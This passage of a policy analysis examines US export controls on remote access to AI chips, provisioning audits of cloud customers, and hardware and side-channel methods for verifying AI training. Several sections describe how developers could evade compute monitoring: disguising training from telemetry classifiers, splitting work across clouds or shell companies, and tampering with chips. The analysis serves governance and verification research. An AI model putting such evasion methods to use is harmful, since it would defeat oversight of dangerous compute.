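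BIS can answer that the new rule controls the chip and not the service. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a transfer within a foreign country includes a change in an item's end use or end user. BIS already restricts chips going to certain military users or weapons programmes, so it can plausibly restrict chips going to a data centre with certain tenants. This argument is quite convincing when a seller exports new hardware and knows what the buyer will do with it.

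BIS's argument is less convincing when an operator simply signs a new customer. The operator still owns the chips, runs them in the same racks and uses them to provide cloud computing. BIS must persuade a court that the customer's nationality turns this into a new end use, or that someone who only rents computing has become an end user of the chip. BIS's claim that some rentals have broken the law since 2023 is weaker still, because its published advice gave companies good reason to believe those rentals were legal. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements "contestable".

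BIS has also undercut its own position by supporting the Remote Access Security Act, which would expressly extend export controls to remote access through the cloud. A challenger could ask why BIS wanted the bill if it already had the power. The bill had not become law as of 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed by the end of the current Congress in early January 2027. If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act with the defence bill, the act's remote-access provisions could settle much of the dispute, depending on their final wording.

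Failing that, a court may take years to decide. The 2018 act exempts BIS's export-control work from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, so a company might have to argue that BIS exceeded its statutory powers, or wait for BIS to penalise it. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, which helps challengers. But few chip sellers will want to risk their export privileges to test the question, and sellers could still refuse to supply a foreign data-centre operator that won in court.

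### Host countries and confidential customers

BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export-control status, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). It may also add the foreign companies involved to the Entity List. Singapore's refusal to enforce other countries' export controls suggests that these threats may not get BIS as much cooperation as it wants.

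Malaysia plans to require disclosure of both chip imports and power use, and comparing the two could help find missing or uninstalled chips. A site that had imported 1,000 H100s would need somewhat more than 1 megawatt to run them all, so if it never drew more than 200 kilowatts, its operator would have to explain where the chips were or why they were idle. The comparison wouldn't identify the site's tenants, and it would help BIS only if Malaysia shared the data. Malaysia has some reason to share it, because BIS considers cooperation when it reviews licences for the country.

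The immediate problem for the industry is that suppliers must ask for information that data centres may have promised to keep secret. Cloud contracts often forbid an operator to name its customers or disclose how much computing they use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing long-term contracts for computing capacity may not give operators the information or protection they need. An operator bound to secrecy can break its contract, ask the customer for permission to disclose, or refuse the supplier's request and risk losing its next shipment. Privacy law may also restrict what the operator can disclose about individual owners.

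Customers may also want to hide how much computing they use from a chip seller that competes with them. But to apply the threshold, the seller only needs to know which customers are restricted companies, how much TPP they receive in total, and whether that information was checked reliably.

An independent auditor could give the seller that information without handing over the full customer list. After examining the contracts and ownership records, the auditor might certify that restricted companies receive 9.4 million TPP across the operator's linked sites, and that the operator could establish who owns every large customer. BIS could still ask the operator for the names if it had a specific concern. Before sellers could rely on the certificate, BIS would have to say whether it counts as "sufficient information". Companies have until 19 January 2027 to raise the question in their comments.

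## Measuring what cloud customers compute: provisioning audits

The November 2026 rule limits how many advanced chips restricted companies can use at a foreign data centre, but it doesn't require anyone to measure what those companies compute. Cloud providers already hold many of the records needed to do so. In a provisioning audit, a provider would calculate how much computing each customer had used, and BIS or an independent auditor would check the result.

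### Where the proposal came from

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, told BIS that renting out computing allows more flexible and precise controls than exporting chips. A provider can cut off a customer the same day, but an exported chip is hard to get back.

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues built on this idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They wanted providers to keep records on their largest AI customers, check what those customers were doing, and refuse service to any that broke the rules. One check was "compute accounting", an estimate of how many operations a customer's work had used.

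Avellar and Grunewald turned compute accounting into an export-control audit. They were writing before BIS regulated remote access, so they had in mind a limit that BIS might set later as a licence condition, such as a cap on the FLOP that a foreign cloud company could provide to non-U.S. customers. The audit would have four steps:

1. The provider collects each customer's allocation logs and billing records, along with utilisation and power data if it has them.
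2. It calculates how many FLOP each of the customer's jobs used.
3. It adds up the jobs and compares the total with the chip-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it sends the totals and supporting records to BIS or an accredited auditor.

They call the method novel and relatively invasive, and rate its effectiveness as medium.

The rule BIS later adopted limits computing power, not the total work done over a period. A restricted company that uses 757 H100s for 90 days has the same total as one that uses 1,514 for 45 days, but only the second exceeds the threshold. A twice-yearly FLOP total would miss some violations. The allocation logs would reveal those violations because they record how many chips each customer had each day.

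### The calculation

The formula for a customer's total is

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Take 758 H100s, the smallest number that exceeds BIS's threshold, running for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. Each has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million × 758 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

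That is about 1/42 of 10²⁶ FLOP, the general reporting threshold that the U.S. government proposed in 2024. At this rate, the customer would need more than ten years to reach it. Reaching it in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s. Heim and colleagues put the number at around 60,000, assuming 34 percent utilisation, but by the formula, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 38,000 would be enough at that utilisation.

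Utilisation is the hardest number to get right. In this formula it means the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that the customer achieves, but monitoring software often reports the share of time the chip was doing any work. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of power problems, puts accelerator utilisation during training at close to 80 percent in many cases, more than twice the figure that Heim and colleagues assumed. Both figures could describe the same machine if the review means the share of time the chips are busy. An auditor who entered 80 percent when the chips were achieving 40 would double the customer's total to 4.7 × 10²⁴.

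This error wouldn't matter for 758 chips, which couldn't perform more than 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days even at full speed. But 35,000 chips would perform 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time at 35 percent utilisation, which is below the threshold, and 1.1 × 10²⁶ at 40 percent, which is above it. A developer with that many chips who didn't want to report would therefore have an obvious reason to claim 35 percent utilisation.

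An auditor can avoid most of these arguments by first assuming that every chip runs at full speed. At that speed, a customer would need about 12,900 H100s to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so the auditor could ask for detailed measurements only from customers with more than that. Regulators would also have to specify whether to count 8-bit or 16-bit operations.

If a provider has no utilisation data, it can estimate utilisation from power draw. But power draw doesn't rise in proportion to computing, so the provider would first have to calibrate the estimate for each type of chip.

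### What a provider can see

The customer's total is an upper limit on the size of any single job. The provider needs other records to find out whether the customer trained a large model or served a finished one to users. Heim and colleagues interviewed people at six cloud companies and reviewed the privacy policies of several. They found that providers already collect most of the useful data for billing and maintenance.

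| Record | Do providers already collect it? | What it can show | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and chip allocation | Yes | How many chips the customer had, for how long, and the largest job they could have run | Hardly |
| Power draw | Yes | How busy the chips were, and whether they worked in a regular rhythm | Yes, at a cost in efficiency |
| Network traffic between servers | Yes | Which servers were working on the same job | Yes, at a cost in efficiency |
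| Activity and memory traffic inside the chip | Some do | What kind of computing the chip was doing | Yes, at a cost in efficiency |
| Code, data and model settings | No | What the customer was computing | Providers don't normally look |

Some customers rent "bare metal", whole servers on which they run all the software themselves. The provider may then have no reliable readings from inside the chip, but it still controls the network and can measure how much power the servers use.

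As with Fleet Intelligence's telemetry, steady activity across thousands of chips suggests training. Heim and colleagues add that a large training run should involve little internet traffic, whereas a customer serving a model has to receive requests and send back answers.

Training also draws power differently from inference (running a finished model), because training chips tend to work in step. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard, Campos and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3 percent headroom in the power supply, because the chips all reached their peaks together, while inference left about 21 percent.

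The distinction between training and inference is less clear for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Producing the answers is inference, so a provider could mistake much of the run for ordinary service to users.

### Experiments on recognising training

Researchers have tested whether software can use such data to recognise training. In a 2022 experiment described by Heim and colleagues, a classifier distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Heim and colleagues warned that researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, and that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

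In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, including physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, on hardware ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate at telling whether a 30-second sample came from training, and it wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the samples that didn't.

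Checking one such sample from each of 1,000 customers who aren't training anything would produce about 31 false alarms. Repeated checks would get rid of the random ones, but a customer whose normal work resembles training would keep triggering the alarm.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their own classifier. Over five rounds, they devised 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or slowing the chip down, and retrained the classifier after each round. The most difficult disguises exploited knowledge of how the classifier worked. The classifier caught 43 to 87 percent of these when it hadn't been trained on the one being tested. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several chips. The multi-chip result is encouraging for BIS because serious training uses many chips, but no machine in the study had more than eight.

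The result also depends on readings that no one has falsified. A provider that controls the server's software can trust the readings even if the customer is trying to hide something. But if the provider is hiding something, BIS can't trust them unless the chips have tamper-resistant hardware, which doesn't yet exist in the form Rahman and Tajdari call for.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around an H200's power cables instead of relying on the server's software. They recorded 930 five-second samples covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the samples into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models not in its training data.

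Gargiulo and Kulp then tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the others. It caught at least 99 percent of the training hidden by three of the disguises. The fourth inserted short updates to a small set of extra weights into long stretches of inference, and the classifier caught only 48 to 88 percent of that training. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 percent. But they wrote the rule to defeat that disguise, so a new disguise might be harder to catch. All their data come from a single chip, and fitting a probe to each of several thousand chips would be a large job.

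A meter on the power supply of a whole building or rack would be much easier to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of training, which alternates about once a second between heavy computing and a quieter phase when the chips exchange results. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so they followed it with a tracking method from sonar. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

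The best disguise Kimpson and colleagues found hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute samples by varying the amount of work in each step. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train a model to the same standard. However, they simulated all the power data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off a false alarm. A trial at a working data centre would be the obvious next step.

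A provider that could distinguish training from inference still wouldn't know whether a customer qualifies for BIS's exception for recommender systems, because companies have to train those too. The provider would also need to distinguish recommenders from language models. The 2022 result suggests that this might be possible, but someone would have to test it on recommenders as large as the ones large retailers use.

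### Checking the provider

A provider that wanted to protect a customer could leave that customer out of the report. An auditor could try to detect the omission by accounting for all of the site's chip-hours. A data centre with 4,000 H100s has 8.64 million chip-hours in 90 days. If it secretly rented 758 of those chips to a restricted company, it would have to pass off about 1.6 million hours as idle time, repairs or another customer's work. False idle time should be visible in the power records, because a busy chip draws far more power than an idle one. But the auditor would first need a reliable count of the chips in the building, so this check works best alongside an inspection.

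Heim and colleagues point out that some providers have an unusually strong incentive to collude with the customer. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, and Microsoft has close financial ties to OpenAI, as Amazon does to Anthropic. They suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections in these cases. No cloud provider keeps records on those who own their chips and use them only for themselves, including anyone training models on smuggled chips.

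Audits can still provide useful information when a customer's work is encrypted. Confidential computing can hide the customer's code and data from the provider, but the provider still knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, and can measure their power draw and network traffic. A customer could also use confidential computing to confirm selected facts about its work, with proofs produced by the chip.

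### Splitting the work among several clouds

A customer can keep the amount of computing each provider measures low by splitting work among several providers. Heim and colleagues thought a high threshold would make this impractical. If the threshold is just above the largest existing models, and the next generation needs ten times as much computing, a developer would have to divide the work among more than ten providers to stay below it. Few providers have enough chips to take part.

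That argument doesn't help with BIS's much lower limit, which a restricted company could avoid by renting 700 H100s from each of five unconnected clouds. Over 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, the company would get about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but each provider would report only 2.2 × 10²⁴.

Training one model across several sites has also become easier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes INTELLECT-1, which its developers trained over the internet, synchronising the machines only once every 38 minutes. Synchronising so rarely makes the job harder to recognise from its network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents. It is unclear whether the method can scale to the largest models, but BIS's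 limit also applies to much smaller ones.

The customer could also use the providers one after another. Renting 32,000 H100s for 30 days from each of three clouds would provide about 10²⁶ FLOP, but each cloud would record only a third of it. For this reason, Heim and colleagues want providers to record how fast a customer computes as well as the total. Any of the three could then see that the customer was computing fast enough to reach the threshold in about three months.

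### Sharing records among providers

Finding work that a customer has split among providers requires combining the providers' records. Avellar and Grunewald propose an information-sharing platform for cloud companies, modelled on a U.S. arrangement that lets banks exchange information about suspected money laundering. The platform would need a way to identify accounts that belong to the same customer. If a Chinese company rented through five shell companies, it would appear as five unrelated customers unless the providers had traced the shell companies' owners.

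Sharing these records could harm honest customers, because several of the largest cloud companies also develop AI models and so compete with some of their customers. Heim and colleagues also warn that exchanging client data could break antitrust law.

The simplest protection is to leave out small customers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing only customers who exceed a threshold of chip-hours in a quarter and are in places with a high risk of restricted uses. A threshold of 100,000 chip-hours, for example, would exclude anyone running fewer than about 46 chips around the clock. It would still include every part of the five-cloud arrangement, since 700 chips running around the clock use about 1.5 million chip-hours in 90 days.

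Providers also wouldn't have to reveal their customers to competitors, because they could send totals to a single auditor. The auditor would match customers across providers and tell BIS only about those whose combined use was too high. It would, however, hold a very sensitive database.

Heim and colleagues suggest several ways to send governments less data:

- Providers could report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects most customers, but a provider that sees one-fifth of a job may have no grounds.
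- They could publish anonymous totals. These would show how fast demand was growing, but nobody could use them to find a divided job, because that requires knowing which records belong to the same customer.
- They could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which would share some information with the United States. This might also reduce conflicts with foreign privacy law.

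A central auditor with a high chip-hour limit seems the best compromise, because it exposes relatively few customers but keeps the identities needed to detect when work has been divided.

### Dangerous work that needs little computing

Weapons development and some other dangerous work may need so little computing that they never stand out in a compute account. Avellar and Grunewald therefore see checks on use as one layer of enforcement, not the main defence against a determined adversary, who might get enough computing from domestic or smuggled chips.

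Executive Order 14110, for example, set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general threshold. At 40 percent utilisation, 758 H100s would reach it in less than four days, and a single server with eight H100s would take about a year. A threshold low enough to cover that server would also cover many ordinary businesses.

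Using a finished model can take even less computation. Someone planning a cyberattack could run an existing model on a few chips and use about as many operations as they would to write accounting software.

For these uses, providers have to rely on what they know about the customer. Avellar and Grunewald propose that customers declare their line of business, planned work and places of operation. An auditor with local knowledge would then compare the declaration with business registries and financial statements. A biology laboratory that used an unusual amount of computing might prompt questions, but one that rented a single server would not. A front company with a plausible business could rent much more without raising suspicion.

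### G42's offer of transparency

In February 2026 G42, an Abu Dhabi company that depends on U.S. chips, announced plans to develop an "assurance framework" for the advanced American chips it operates. The framework would be a version of compute accounting for G42's own data centres. It is connected to Pax Silica, a U.S.-led economic security initiative that the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

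Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* reports that the plan includes access controls, staff screening, continuous logging, and cryptographic tracking of computing use. It also includes tracking of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Token counts could give an auditor a second way to estimate FLOP. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token when it serves users, and about six in training. A model with 100 billion parameters that processed a trillion tokens for users would have used roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If an estimate based on chip-hours were ten times as high, G42 would have to explain what else the chips were doing.

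Jacob Helberg, the U.S. undersecretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan before a House committee (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). G42 has said that its newly approved chips will operate under a compliance system that meets BIS guidelines. The UAE Embassy says that advanced U.S. chips reached the Emirates in May 2026 and that G42 gives American partners "continuous, verifiable visibility" over them.

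The embassy is hardly a neutral source, and visibility over chips could mean only that the partners know where the chips are. G42 doesn't appear to have published an outside audit or a description of what the partners can see. BIS could settle the matter by requiring G42, as a condition of its next licence, to report twice a year on each large customer's computing. G42 would find it hard to object, since it has already said it will build the tools to produce such a report.

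## Verifying computations on the chip: training logs and programmable limits

A provisioning audit relies on the cloud provider's records, which a dishonest provider can alter. Some researchers want the evidence to come from the chip instead. In some designs the chip would log traces of its work for an inspector to check later, and in others it would block computations that break a rule. Most of these designs are for treaties between states, so they have to withstand a government that owns the chips and wants to cheat, which is a stronger opponent than BIS usually faces.

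### Training logs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to detect large training runs that break an agreed rule, such as a limit on total computing or a ban on certain data. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) Training keeps changing a model's weights, and the weights at any moment depend on all the data and settings that the developer has used so far. A copy of the weights from a chip's memory can therefore identify the run that produced it. The scheme has five steps:

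1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the work, copies the weights in the chip's memory to the owner's storage and computes their hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the numbers change. It keeps the hash on the chip or sends it, signed, to a server that the verifier trusts.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, consisting of the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints.
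3. An inspector picks chips at random, collects their hashes and examines the chips for tampering.
4. The developer supplies the transcript that matches each hash. The verifier picks a few segments, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and sees whether the result is close to the next checkpoint.
5. If the transcript holds up, the verifier uses it to work out how much computing the run took and whether it followed the rules.

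The snapshots can be rare. In Shavit's example, each chip takes one every ten days on average. An inspector who examined about 60 chips a year from an owner of 100,000 H100s would then have a 90 percent chance of catching a training run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP within a month of its end. Catching runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, among ten million chips three times as fast as an H100, would take roughly 230 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

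These numbers are valid only if several assumptions hold. The owner must not be able to replace the logging firmware, so the chip has to reject firmware that its maker hasn't signed, and the maker must never sign a version without logging. The timing of the snapshots must also be unpredictable, or the owner could load innocuous weights just before each one.

The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory, and to distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit had no reliable way to make that distinction and would exempt some chips until someone found one. Until then, the inspector could check only the chips that the owner had agreed to have monitored. Random inspections also require a registry of chip owners, which BIS lacks.

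The hardest assumption is that nobody can invent a false transcript that leads to the same weights. By 2023 researchers had fooled early versions of this check, and Shavit left a provably secure version to future work. Requiring every run to start from random weights generated by a known method would stop a developer from reporting one long run as several short ones. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

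Last, somebody has to repeat the training without stealing the model. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of machines that both sides have checked, with no outside connection. The developer would load the real transcript there, and only the result of the check would come out. A U.S. agency and a Chinese company would probably find it very hard to agree on such a cluster, but BIS and a cloud company in Malaysia that wants its next export licence might be able to.

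### Calculations that don't repeat exactly

Computers round numbers as they calculate, and different chips round at different points. The 2026 paper *Hawkeye* gives an example in which the same calculation produces 0 on Nvidia's L40S chip and 0.0020 on its A100. Such differences build up over many training steps, so an honest developer's checkpoint won't exactly match the verifier's.

The verifier therefore has to accept results that are close enough. If the tolerance is too tight, honest developers will fail, and if it is too loose, a cheater can pass off small changes as rounding errors. Checking shorter segments leaves less time for errors to build up, but it requires more checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes. Both sides could also agree on a standard way to round, or the verifier could use the same model of chip as the developer.

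Liu and Sharma (2026) built a working system of this kind in *Training Witnesses*, but to check scientific claims rather than enforce treaties. Their software fingerprints the weights after every update and reruns a random sample of the updates. Someone who cheats must either change many weights, which the reruns are likely to catch, or alter the fingerprint. They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest model, it added at most 19 percent to training time and 11 percent to memory use.

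A 19 percent slowdown would add about 17 days to a 90-day run. Shavit expected developers to accept a 1 percent overhead much more easily than a 20 percent one, so the slowdown would probably need to be smaller before large developers accepted it. The security is also too weak for a treaty. The program that signs the records runs on the developer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy or imitate it because its code is scrambled. A state intelligence agency might be able to do so even if a graduate student trying to climb a leaderboard could not.

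### A guarantee processor in a sealed box

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would move the checking from the developer's software to separate hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could count operations, record hashes of the training data, and encrypt and sign what leaves the enclosure. Guarantee processors in different enclosures could combine their records to cover a training run that uses thousands of chips.

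If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign anything. The circuit could also destroy the AI chip by blowing fuses inside it. The design keeps this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can sabotage the chip by setting off the circuit over a network.

The guarantees are called "flexible" because the guarantee processor is programmable. Governments could start with a simple rule about location and later add one about training without replacing the hardware. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the processor also needs a dependable clock for rules that expire and some physical protection of its own in case an attacker gets through the enclosure.

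### Reporting, proving and blocking

A chip with such hardware could do three quite different things for a regulator.

A chip could report a fact, such as the number of operations it performed last month. This needs the least new hardware, because the H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes adapting them as the cheapest option but also the easiest to defeat, because firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them for debugging. If an owner falsifies the count, the regulator may be able to detect this by comparing the count with the power bill. Reporting is also fairly acceptable politically, though the owner has to reveal how busy its chips are.

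The chip could instead prove that the owner complied, for example by signing a statement that a model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, without giving the exact total. Owners should find this easier to accept. But the regulator never sees the underlying numbers, so it can't notice if they look odd and has to rely entirely on the program that counted the FLOP and the key that signed the statement.

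The chip could also block a computation. In one design for the H100, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each control a piece of essential logic. Each circuit would have a usage allowance and would stop the logic it controls when the allowance ran out, unless the owner had obtained a new licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 percent of the chip's 80 billion. In a milder version, a chip whose licence had expired would slow to 1 percent of its normal speed.

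Of the three, only blocking would work on a smuggler who ignores letters from BIS, because a diverted chip would run out of allowance. It is also the most dangerous if it goes wrong. A false report misleads a regulator, but a stolen licensing key or a failed licence server could shut down legitimate data centres, including those of hospitals and banks.

Whoever issues the licences would also have power over every country that uses the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates remote disabling as politically "speculative" for this reason. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That might reassure rival states under a treaty, but under U.S. export controls the licensor would presumably be BIS alone. Nvidia rejects remote kill switches of this kind, and the Chip Security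 Act wouldn't direct Commerce to require them.

A system for verifying computations can also block them. One option in the flexHEG design is for the guarantee processor to stop the chip if the owner doesn't install a firmware update about every three months. A buyer who agreed only to verification would then own a chip that stops working without regular updates from somebody else.

### What a yes-or-no answer protects

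A yes-or-no answer is private mainly because it carries at most one bit of information. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up 1.6 trillion bits. A device that could send only one such answer a day would release about 3,650 bits in ten years, far too few to steal the model.

Some of the technology for such answers exists. Confidential computing, which the H100 prototype used for location checks, lets two parties encrypt their data so that only a specific program on a specific chip can read it. Both can inspect the program beforehand, and the chip signs the result to show which program produced it. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used this technology to run confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

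A cloud operator could use the same approach to show that a Chinese customer qualifies for BIS's exception for recommender systems. The chips would sign a statement that they had run only an approved recommender program, without revealing its code or the users' data. The statement would have to cover every hour on every chip the customer rented, because any gap could hide other work. In April 2025, confidential computing on Nvidia's chips didn't support jobs spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

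A verifier can learn a lot from yes-or-no answers if it can keep asking questions. For example, if it may ask whether a run used less than *X* FLOP and choose *X* each time, it could halve the range with each question and narrow the total to about a millionth of the original range in twenty questions. An agreement would therefore have to specify which questions the verifier may ask and limit how often it may ask them.

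Users might still distrust the device because they can't see whether it sends only the answer. Publishing the design would help, but a buyer also needs to know that the factory followed it. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its published design as an unsolved problem. A later firmware update could also change what the device sends. The company that designed the chip normally approves those updates, so a buyer in Abu Dhabi or Jakarta would be relying on an American company under American law. Customers who rent the chips have even less control, since the operator and BIS might agree on the questions without telling them.

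A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need to trust hardware. It proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and anyone can check it. But producing the proof takes a lot of computation, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) treats as the main problem for better hardware to solve. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs up to a second to prove each update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, each update of a 100-billion-parameter model could take nearly three hours to prove, and a training run may involve hundreds of thousands of updates.

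### Owners who can open the box

A chip's owner can keep it in a laboratory indefinitely, and Shavit accepts the general view among security engineers that someone with unlimited physical access can eventually defeat a chip's protections. Most such attacks leave physical damage, so the scheme relies on inspectors to detect them afterwards.

Existing secure hardware has a discouraging record. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to get information out of SGX, a protected area in Intel's processors, or to disrupt it. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could also hack current versions of confidential computing. They warn that insecure AI chips may need replacing, because a software patch can't always fix a flaw in a circuit.

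*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the standard should be tamper evidence, meaning that interference leaves traces an inspector can find, as with the IAEA's seals. This is much more achievable than hardware that no state can break into. But tamper evidence is useful only if someone inspects the chip, and BIS can't inspect a chip it has lost track of in Shenzhen.

For export controls, the resources needed to attack each chip may matter more than whether an attack is possible. If each chip has its own key and extracting one takes a week in a good laboratory, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would need 10,000 weeks of laboratory time. A flaw in firmware that all the chips share would be far worse, because the smuggler could use the same attack on every chip.

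### Sensors and network taps

Verifiers can avoid trusting the owner's chips by attaching their own equipment to them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a sensor on one H200's power supply. In earlier studies, including Gargiulo and Kulp's, software learned to recognise training. Kimpson's method recorded only the work that the operator had declared, such as serving a model to users, and flagged anything that looked different, so it didn't need examples of every way an operator might disguise undeclared work.

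The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained forbidden training, including training under five kinds of disguise. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work on the test day, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The results are better than the earlier classifiers achieved on their hardest cases, but they come from a single chip and a small model, and Kimpson didn't test the check against an operator who adapted the disguise to the detector.

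The weak point is the first recording. If the verifier forgets to record some permitted work, the check usually raises constant alarms, so the mistake is obvious. But if the operator runs training during the recording, the check can later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. The verifier would therefore need to control the machine during the recording, which requires more access than clamping a sensor to a cable. Gargiulo and Kulp think a regulator would probably have to monitor such probes continuously on site.

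Other proposals involve monitoring the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later pick some of the hashes and ask for the original data, and a secure facility would repeat the computations to check whether the declared work produced that data. Optical splitters would give each side its own copy of the signal, so neither would have to trust the other's processor. The gateway would also rewrite parts of the traffic in which an operator could hide messages.

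The gateway wouldn't stop secret training, but it would make the resulting model hard to send out over the network. Someone could still carry the model out on a disk, so the building would need guards or cameras. The proposal is a specification, not a finished device. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts.

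A cruder option is to limit the network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group but a very slow connection to anything else. The slow connection could carry answers to users but not the much larger volume of data that chips usually exchange during large training runs. This needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code. However, the limit would have to tighten as methods for training over slow connections improve.

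*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, adopts some of these ideas and provides for measuring chips' power use, heat and network traffic. If the treaty's technical body decided that such methods weren't good enough, owners would have to switch the chips off and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Owners would therefore bear the consequences of inadequate monitoring methods, and few cloud companies would accept that condition to get an export licence.

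*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and only four include checks built into the chip. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. BIS needs the host country's cooperation, so it has less access than a treaty inspector would and therefore more to gain from technology that works remotely.

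### What exists, and how long the rest would take

Researchers have tested several parts of these schemes, but mostly on one chip or a small model:

| Approach | State of public work | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs with repeated segments | Liu and Sharma ran a system on models of up to 2 billion parameters | Relies on software that the developer must not be able to break |
| Confidential computing | On sale in Nvidia chips; the UK has piloted it for safety tests | Probably not secure against a state |
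| Power sensor | Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours on one H200 | No test on a large cluster |
| Network gateway | Cankaya and colleagues published a specification | Nobody has reported building one |
| Guarantee processor and enclosure | Design; no working prototype as of April 2026, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Tamper protection and effect on speed |
| Built-in usage limits | Circuit designs; no working prototype as of April 2026, according to the same review | New chips, and agreement on who issues licences |

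The estimates of development time differ mainly because they assume different hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading chip companies to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. If development started in December 2026, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of a flexHEG in under two years and add it to existing chips. The flexHEG designers are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. They think strong physical protection could take several years.

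The longer estimate is safer for anything that requires a new chip. For sensors and network gateways, a trial within two years seems realistic if someone pays for it. The Chip Security Act would require a study of further mechanisms, which could give Commerce a reason to fund such a trial.
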